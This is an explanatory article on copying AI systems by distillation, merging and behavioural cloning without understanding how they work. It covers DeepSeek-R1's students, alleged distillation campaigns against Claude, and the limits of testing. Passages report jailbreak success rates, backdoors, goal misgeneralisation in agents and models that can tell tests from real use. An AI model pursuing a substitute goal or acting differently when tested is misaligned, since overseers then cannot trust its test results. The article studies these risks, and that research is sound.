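# Copying capable systems without understanding how they work

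## How a system can be copied before it is understood

People can copy a working system without knowing how it works. A copy is a system that does what another system does, whether or not it works the same way inside. Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal computations produce a system's behaviour, well enough to predict that behaviour in new situations. In artificial intelligence, developers can often reproduce an ability before anyone can explain it, because they obtain their systems by automated training instead of designing them part by part.

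The Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-documented case in January 2025. It had trained a large language model (a program that produces text), DeepSeek-R1, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering questions in mathematics, programming and science. It then passed this ability on to six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure. Engineers gave a large set of problems to an intermediate version of R1, sampled several answers to each, and threw away those that were wrong or hard to read. That left about 600,000 worked solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, partly from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 804,745. They then trained each small model to reproduce these texts, going through the set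 two or three times, without any further training.

Researchers call the model being imitated the teacher and the model that imitates it the student. The table compares R1 with three of its students and with GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024 that does not write out long reasoning. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions, and Codeforces gives competitive programmers ratings similar to those in chess.

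| Model | AIME 2024, % solved | GPQA Diamond, % correct | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 1691 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 49.1 | 1189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 954 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 759 |

The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions, so it had learned only part of what the teacher could do. DeepSeek also tried to give the 32-billion-weight Qwen model the same ability without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of trial and error. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student of the same size. Imitation worked better, and it did not require anyone to know how R1 reasons. DeepSeek offered the finished students to other researchers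 to help them study how such reasoning works.

### Weights, tokens and training

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The smallest student above has 1.5 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base with R1, has 671 billion.

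A language model does this calculation on text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then produces one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the score. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The program picks a token according to these next-token probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so it produces long answers, including R1's chains of reasoning, one token at a time.

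Training uses a large body of text to set the network's weights, which start at random values. At each position in the text, the training program takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually came next and computes an error, −log *p*, which is small when *p* is high. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions, the network predicts text well. No engineer chose any of the individual weights, and none is labeled with its purpose. The developers therefore understand very little of the resulting calculation, even though they know the training procedure completely.

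A base model is a trained network used as the starting point for other models. Fine-tuning trains such a network further, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The six students were fine-tuned from Alibaba and Meta models, so each can inherit traits from both the base model that supplied its initial weights and the teacher that generated its training examples. A base model may itself have been fine-tuned; for example, the largest student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. DeepSeek produced R1's reasoning through this kind of trial and error.

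Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. If one layer holds a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a tall, narrow table *B* and a short, wide table *A*. The layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. When *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the add-on contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the almost 16.8 million in *W*. People who could never afford to train a large model can therefore afford to adapt one. The frozen weights keep whatever flaws they contain, although the add-on may mask those flaws or change how they show.

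### What a copier copies

The ways of copying differ in what the copier takes from the original, and hence in what kind of access the copier needs.

- Recorded actions. The copier has a log of what a demonstrator did in each situation, for example a human driver's steering at each moment of a trip, and trains a system to predict the action from the situation. This is behavioural cloning.
- Outputs. The copier sends questions to a teacher and trains a student on the replies. This is distillation. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, separate two forms of it. In logit distillation the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry information about the alternatives that the teacher nearly chose. In sequence distillation the student sees only text that the teacher wrote. It learns less from each token,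 but the copier needs nothing more than an ordinary customer gets. DeepSeek used sequence distillation.
- Weights. The copier has the files of several trained models and combines their numbers by arithmetic, for instance by averaging them. This is model merging, and it needs little or no further training.
- Physical structure. The copier maps the parts of a system and their connections and simulates them in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. This is emulation, and its best-known proposed object is the brain.

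The most extreme case is an exact copy of a model's weights file. With the same software and settings, the copy gives the same next-token probabilities as the original for every input, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Someone can make it without training a model or understanding how it works. The copy keeps every flaw, including any backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger).

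Even so, a perfect copy of a model may lack some of the original service's protections, because they are not all in the model file. DeepSeek runs R1 behind a separate risk control system. It tested the model with and without that system, using unsafe questions combined with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the system and 4.3% of the time with it. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the system, and *DeepSeek-R1* advises developers to add similar controls.

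### The cost and scale of copying

DeepSeek estimated that training R1 and its immediate predecessor cost $294,000, assuming that each processor rents for two dollars an hour. Making the teaching examples took 5,000 processor hours, or $10,000, about 3% of the total. In distillation, these examples are all that a copier needs from the teacher. The figures exclude fine-tuning the students and the much larger job of training the base model underneath R1.

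Most large developers distil their own models to get cheaper versions for their customers. In 2026 a dispute broke out over companies distilling other companies' models. In a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take the abilities of American models, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. On 23 February the American developer Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in a White House memo that such campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the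 cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives the fullest count. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) in 17 days of June and July, and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. These total about 190 million. Alibaba's June and September figures cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would count many exchanges twice.

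The total number of exchanges overstates the amount of training material by an unknown factor, because not every exchange became a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges. Zhipu used most of its traffic in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its development software. But the factor would have to be very large for the amount of training material to be small. If only one in 150 of Alibaba's exchanges became a usable example, Alibaba would still have had about a million, more than DeepSeek used for its six student models.

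On 8 September 2026 the US government made the accusation formally, when the NSA issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). According to MeriTalk, a news outlet for government technology, the agencies allege that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. DeepSeek's 804,745 examples averaged about 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, so the alleged total is at least the right order of magnitude for a copy of that kind. The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*), but object to its covert use on an industrial scale.

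Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about the June accusation, and did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation to compress models. That is true, and the American agencies concede it, but it does not address whether Alibaba's staff ran the accounts. SenseTime also has a stake in the matter, because Anthropic accused it in September of buying records of Claude conversations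 for distillation.

The counts call for some caution because Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its attributions. The government's list overlaps heavily with Anthropic's, but this is only partial corroboration, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them. The existence of large campaigns seems well supported, but the evidence for the exact split between companies comes mostly from Anthropic.

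### How much of a model researchers can explain

Progress in explaining models has been much slower. The field of interpretability tries to work out what the calculations inside a network do. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached particular answers. In one case they followed it planning a rhyme before writing the line. They judged that the method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only a fraction of the calculation, and a prompt of some tens of words took a person a few hours to work through.

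That quarter is a share of prompts the researchers picked, and nobody has a good way to measure the equivalent share of everything the model does. The figure is also from early 2025 and covers one model and one method, but the field's direction since then does not suggest that a full account was close. By the end of 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had shifted its main aim from complete reverse-engineering to partial methods that help with specific safety problems.

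DeepSeek's study of R1 is a good example of what usually takes the place of an explanation. To follow how reasoning developed during training, three experts listed words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the team counted them in the model's output. The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. These counts are useful evidence about what the model writes, but they don't explain the calculation that makes it go back and correct an error, or let anyone predict when that correction will fail. DeepSeek could nonetheless reproduce the habit in six other networks by training them on a set of examples.

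No blueprint exists for checking the copy, so a copier in this position can miss important differences from the original. Anthropic claims in its September report that Claude's safeguards do not carry over when another laboratory distils the model. It also claims that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges collected from Claude to train it contain little on those subjects. Anthropic gives no measurements for either claim in the report, and it has an interest in making unauthorised copies look dangerous. If both claims are true, the copy lacks safeguards that the original's makers added deliberately and has abilities that someone reading the training examples would not expect.

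Copying could transfer flaws in the same way. DeepSeek filtered its reasoning examples for wrong answers, mixed languages and unreadable text, but a flaw that caused none of these would have passed the filter. For now, only experiments can show which of the original's properties survive copying and which are transferred without anyone noticing.

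## Deciding which properties the copy must keep

Experimenters must specify a property before they can test whether a copy has kept it. "Still aligned" usually means that the copy still acts as its makers intend, but that covers at least five different properties. A copied customer-service model might answer billing questions well but give out a customer's address to a caller who claims to be a police officer. It might also describe every product in its training examples correctly but mislead people about a new one. The table lists the five properties, with an observation that would be good evidence for each.

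| Property | Evidence that the copy has kept it |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour on ordinary inputs | Few or no failures on a large random sample of the requests it will get in use |
| Resistance to manipulation | Few successes for skilled people who attack this particular copy and adapt to its answers |
| Behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Good results on inputs that differ from the training examples in ways likely to occur in use |
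| Behaviour under rare conditions | Good results on inputs that deliberately include the condition |
| The goals that produce the behaviour | Good choices where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, or an account of the internal computation that predicts those choices |

Testing a copy on a random sample of ordinary inputs can establish how it behaves on such inputs, within a known margin of error. The sample will mostly leave out attacks, unfamiliar situations and rare conditions, so it provides little evidence of how the copy handles them. Goals are even harder to check, because two systems can have different goals and still give the same outputs.

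### What a clean test result proves

A copy could handle 10,000 requests well, all drawn at random from those it will get in use, and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tests turn up no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 tests, the limit is therefore about 3 in 10,000.

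At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses would require about 30 million tests without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to fidelity, which is how often a copy gives the same output as the original. Two systems that agree on all 10,000 test inputs may still disagree on 3 in every 10,000 others. R1's students scored well below R1 on the same questions, so their agreement with it was far below that level.

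The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would raise the limit to about 3%. It also assumes that the tester recognises every failure; a tester who misses half of them should double the limit. Most importantly, it assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use. If they don't, no correction factor can make the limit valid. For instance, an attacker does not choose requests at random, so a copy that fails on 3 in 10,000 ordinary requests could fail on every request the attacker sends.

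A sample can miss rare conditions even when it comes from the right source. A condition that occurs in one request in ten million has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A query that draws a refusal may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a harmful answer, and their method estimates that chance instead of recording a pass. It then uses the ten riskiest queries in the test set to extrapolate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This improves on counting passes, but the method also assumes that test queries and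 real ones come from the same source, so it can't detect a condition that the source lacks, such as the secret trigger of a backdoor.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can do equally well on a test and behave differently elsewhere, even if the same procedure produced both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new examples from the same source as its training data. Arbitrary details then determine which of these models it returns.

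One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times on the same labelled photographs and changed only the seed. On ordinary test photographs the models averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so most probably scored between 15% and 25%. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The models also disagreed more often than expected from their scores. On average, two models gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photographs, and to 51% of the pictures in a set that shows objects in varied positions and settings.

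A copier who trains a student until it matches the teacher's test score is in the same position. Many possible students would have matched that score, and it does not show whether this one also matches the teacher on pixelated images or other inputs it will encounter. Testers can distinguish such students by altering the inputs in ways that matter in practice, known as stress testing, but only for the alterations they think to try.

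Resistance to manipulation varies in a similar way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to base models with a billion weights each, which differed in their training text, their random seed or both. They then measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts worked on each of the 150 resulting models. When two models came from the same base model, the prompts' success rates had a correlation of 0.984, so almost exactly the same prompts worked on both. When the base models shared their training text but not their seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the text as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. The text had a larger effect on how often jailbreaks succeeded overall.

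These models are small and none was distilled from another, so the result may not fully apply to distilled models. If it does, a list of attacks that failed against the original is good evidence about a copy made from the same base model and weaker evidence about a copy made from a different one. R1's students started from Qwen and Llama models rather than R1's own base model, so R1's safety results would be weaker evidence about them.

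Seeds may affect broader misbehaviour too. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code sometimes makes it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested two seeds per model, and in three models the effect was statistically significant with only one of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the alignment score dropped by 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. The estimates are noisy, and the two runs of a given model may not really differ. But a developer who had made only the Llama run with the smaller drop could easily have concluded that the model was unaffected.

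### The same behaviour from a different goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the system keeps its abilities but pursues something other than the goal its training rewarded.

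No test of behaviour on the training levels could have distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Suppose a different agent really did pursue coins, and someone trained a copy of it on recordings from those levels. The copy could reproduce every recorded move and still have learned to go right.

In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Langosco and colleagues took the term "goal misgeneralisation" from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) when they revised their own paper. *Goal Misgeneralization* also repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, but a language model could have picked up any of a great many substitutes for the intended goal, and nobody can list them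 all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general mathematical argument that an agent may learn the wrong goal if its training environment is ambiguous between two.

Later experiments suggest that a copy's base model matters here as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most of the agents learned to seek one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. The researchers tested each agent in 276 new kinds of maze containing two objects. A simple ranking of the objects predicted which one the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. Maze agents are very different from language models, but a copy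 could keep tendencies from its base model in the same way.

Training can even improve a model's test results while making it useless elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. This training selected Alice, so accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary training. Leading models can often distinguish a test from real use, and that distinction could have the same effect as the labels.

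### Whether a close copy of a safe system is safe

If tests cannot settle the matter, a copier might hope that closeness to a trusted original will. The researcher Paul Christiano built a proposal for training very capable AI around a version of this hope. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, sets out the steps:

1. Engineers train a model, A₀, to do a task as a trusted human expert, H, would do it.
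2. H takes on harder work with many copies of A₀ as assistants. One copy might schedule meetings while another balances a budget, and H combines the results. This is amplification.
3. Engineers train a new model, A₁, to reproduce the results of the whole team quickly and cheaply. This is distillation.
4. H works with copies of A₁, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, each round computes A₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₜ)). The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good outcome is. Each model only has to copy a system that people already have reason to trust, and the team of human and assistants grows more capable each round.

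Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary. Some human experts must be able to extend their abilities indefinitely by delegating. Amplification must not introduce goals that the human would reject. Distillation must preserve alignment robustly in every round. If one distillation introduces a bad goal, the next team contains many assistants that have it, and the next model learns from that team.

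In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But he argued that how much safety an inexact copy loses depends on how it differs from the original. He would trust a copy of Christiano fairly well if its only difference were five fewer IQ points. But if all anyone knew was that people could not tell the copy from a human, it might do any harm that people cannot detect.

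Yudkowsky illustrated the gap with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program to check that it works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. Training can reward what people can check, so a copy trained this way may have extra properties that no one asked for. An exact imitation would avoid the problem, but he thought it an enormous thing to ask. Building a machine that plays Go indistinguishably from the Japanese master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. By the same reasoning, a system that could imitate a human perfectly would probably be more capable than the human, and its builders would need to trust it before they had the method meant to produce trustworthy systems.

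Christiano conceded much of this in his replies in the same post. He did not think perfect imitation was plausible, and he did not rely on it. He planned to add two safeguards. The first, which he called informed oversight, uses a more capable system with access to the weaker one's inner workings to check whether an action has a hidden harmful purpose. The second is a set of techniques for worst-case behaviour, which search for situations where the system would act badly or try to establish that there are none. Imperfect copies would make many mistakes, but he wanted an arrangement in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in its training or design pushes it that way, and that inaccuracy alone need not have this effect. He added that if either safeguard proved impossible, he would largely give up hope for the approach.

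The two therefore agree that resemblance alone does not guarantee safety, but disagree about whether anyone can find and remove the harmful differences. Christiano's answer offers limited reassurance to someone copying a system without mechanistic understanding, because informed oversight depends on insight into how the copy works. The early amplification experiments did not resolve the dispute, because they lacked feedback from actual humans and so could not show whether a person's values survive distillation. Christiano and Amodei, writing for OpenAI, described this work as preliminary and expected later versions to include such feedback.

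### Losses over many copies

Iterated distillation produces copies of copies, so a small risk of losing a property in each round can add up. Suppose each copy has a 0.99 chance of keeping a property that the system before it had. The chance that the property survives 50 successive copies is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If engineers instead made all 50 copies directly from the original, each would have a 0.99 chance of keeping it.

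The value 0.99 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The chance of surviving 50 copies rises to 0.95 if the value is 0.999 and falls to 0.08 if it is 0.95. By the reasoning used above for tests, someone would have to make 299 copies without a loss to be 95% confident that the risk of loss per copy is below 1%. They would also need a test that detects every loss.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that losses are independent, which is doubtful when engineers use the same procedure every time. If 99 procedures in 100 always preserve the property and the other always destroys it, an engineer who picks one at random and uses it for every copy has a 0.99 chance of still having the property after 50 copies, the same as after one. Small changes that accumulate have the opposite effect. If they raise the risk of loss from 1% by a tenth of a percentage point with each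 copy, the chance that the property survives 50 copies drops to about 0.17.

The figure of 0.61 also assumes that nobody repairs a loss. Christiano argued against this assumption in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls a system corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find and correct its mistakes. A corrigible system with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants would still know that the overseer wants the error fixed, so it would tend to build successors with a more accurate idea. Christiano compares a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small missteps correct themselves. If each new copy has a 1% chance of losing a property and a 10% chance of regaining it once lost, the probability that a copy has it settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91.

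*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* replies that developers will not manage to repair the most important faults. It compares them to a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. The builder finds and fixes the leaks, but the ship also has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Developers have no such theory for AI, and their usual fix, training against the bad behaviour they have seen, may hide a fault without removing its cause. Both essays argue from analogy rather than experiment, so the true repair rate is unknown. It is probably much higher for faults that show up in testing than for those that appear only under new conditions. If nobody can repair the second kind at all, the estimate for that kind goes back to 0.61.

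## Imitating recorded actions

To copy a system by behavioural cloning, engineers record a demonstrator at work, pairing each situation (such as a camera image) with the action the demonstrator took (such as a steering angle). They fit a model, usually a neural network, that predicts the action from the situation, then connect its output to the controls. Nobody has to know why the demonstrator chose each action.

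A famous early example is ALVINN, a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-drawn road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Training took about half an hour, while the university's engineers had spent many months writing steering programs of similar quality by hand.

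Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel image, passed it through five hidden units and produced 30 outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about four miles per hour, the training program adjusted the weights to bring the outputs closer to the person's steering. After about five minutes, the network could drive on that road and on stretches it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

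Pomerleau saw that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back there. He used a computer to shift each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each shift. Each recorded image gave 15 examples, counting the original. This worked because he could calculate the right steering for a displaced van. In many other tasks, only the demonstrator could supply the right action.

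### How small errors add up

A clone must be able to recover from errors because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the loss these errors can cause. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each wrong step adds a loss of at most 1, and the clone's average error rate per step is ε on situations from the expert's own runs. The chance of at least one error during the task is then at most *T*ε. If the clone cannot recover, one error can spoil all *T* steps, so the expected extra loss is at most *T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε. If the clone recovers at once, each error adds a loss of only 1, and the expected total is about *T*ε.

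With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the limit on the expected loss is 10 without recovery and 0.1 with it. The loss reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step, with a 10% chance of error there and none afterwards, which still averages 0.001 per step. If the errors are spread evenly, the clone has a 9.5% chance of going wrong at some point, with about half the task left on average, so the expected loss is about 4.9. That is still 49 times the loss with recovery. Doubling the length of the task raises the limit to 40 without recovery, but only to 0.2 with it.

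A clone that matches the expert in 99.9% of recorded situations may therefore drive well or poorly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that tests on recorded driving cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, because the model's actions in such a test do not change what happens next.

More recordings of the same kind may not help either. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a person playing a kart-racing game on a track the kart could fall off. Training on more laps did not make the clone fall less often, because the person drove nearly the same way every time. They also cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do right next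 to one and often got stuck there.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Engineers record the expert and train a clone on the recordings.
2. They let the clone act, and save the situations it reaches.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those situations.
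4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone on the whole set and go back to step 2.

After the last round, DAgger keeps the clone that performs best in validation. In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the clone no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. In Mario, the clones learned to get unstuck because they had been stuck in earlier rounds and the expert had labelled those moments.

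The method changes the bound because ε is now measured in situations that the clone itself reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε plus a constant. If the expert could undo any mistake at a cost of 5, the main term in the example above would be 0.5. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

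DAgger also needs an expert who stays available during training, and it requires letting partly trained clones make mistakes, which may be unacceptable in a real car. Both requirements are easier to meet when the expert is a computer program. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

### When plain cloning is enough

Plain cloning often works better than the *T*²ε bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains part of the reason. Earlier analyses combined the bound with standard estimates of how fast ε falls with more data, and implied that a task twice as long could need four times as many demonstrations. The paper instead analyzes how likely a clone trained on *n* complete demonstrations is to depart from the expert anywhere in a run.

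A clone can be trained on the error −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the expert's action. Language models use the same error. The sum of this error over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone would have chosen the expert's entire sequence of actions. Training therefore fits whole runs, and a longer run carries more information about the expert. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound on the clone's chance of departing from it during a run shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, and does not grow with the number of steps, *T*. A departure adds at most *T* to the total cost, so a task twice as long needs only twice as many demonstrations to keep the same bound on extra cost. If training selects from *N* candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), then with probability 1 − δ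 the extra cost is at most 8*T* log(2*N*/δ)/*n*. For a million candidates, 100 steps and δ = 0.05, that is about 14,000/*n*.

This result requires that the candidates include the expert's exact policy and that the clone use the same weights at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method has a better guarantee across all such problems, even if it can question the expert as DAgger does. But if the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with *T*² again in the worst case. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the penalty for long tasks can also return.

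Their experiments met the main condition by design, because the expert was a neural network and the clone was a new network of the same shape. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, clones fell no further behind the expert as the task got longer. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, they fell further behind, because longer strings needed a more complex expert.

A human demonstrator is a much harder case, because people vary their actions and no one knows whether a given network can represent a person's way of driving exactly. The guarantee also assumes that the clone will work in the same environment as the expert, with the same mix of starting situations, so it does not cover new conditions. It is still a good reason not to dismiss plain cloning for long tasks.

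### Predicting the action from the wrong cue

A clone can also fail by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving clones. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered, so it has to rely on what is in front of the car. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the clone that sees the dashboard fails because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light does not come on until it brakes.

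More input can therefore make a clone worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving clones in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. The clone with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38, needing 2.94 interventions compared with 1.30, and covering about half the distance. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled tests. When they added a small symbol showing the previous action to the screen in the game Pong, clones predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

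Clones tend to rely on a recent path or previous action because people usually continue what they are doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which a clone given past observations learns to repeat its last action. In a related failure, a clone given its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Pomerleau had guarded against a version of this in the first ALVINN. One input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and the network had to output the same information for the current image. Early in training, he set this input at random so that the network could not copy it.

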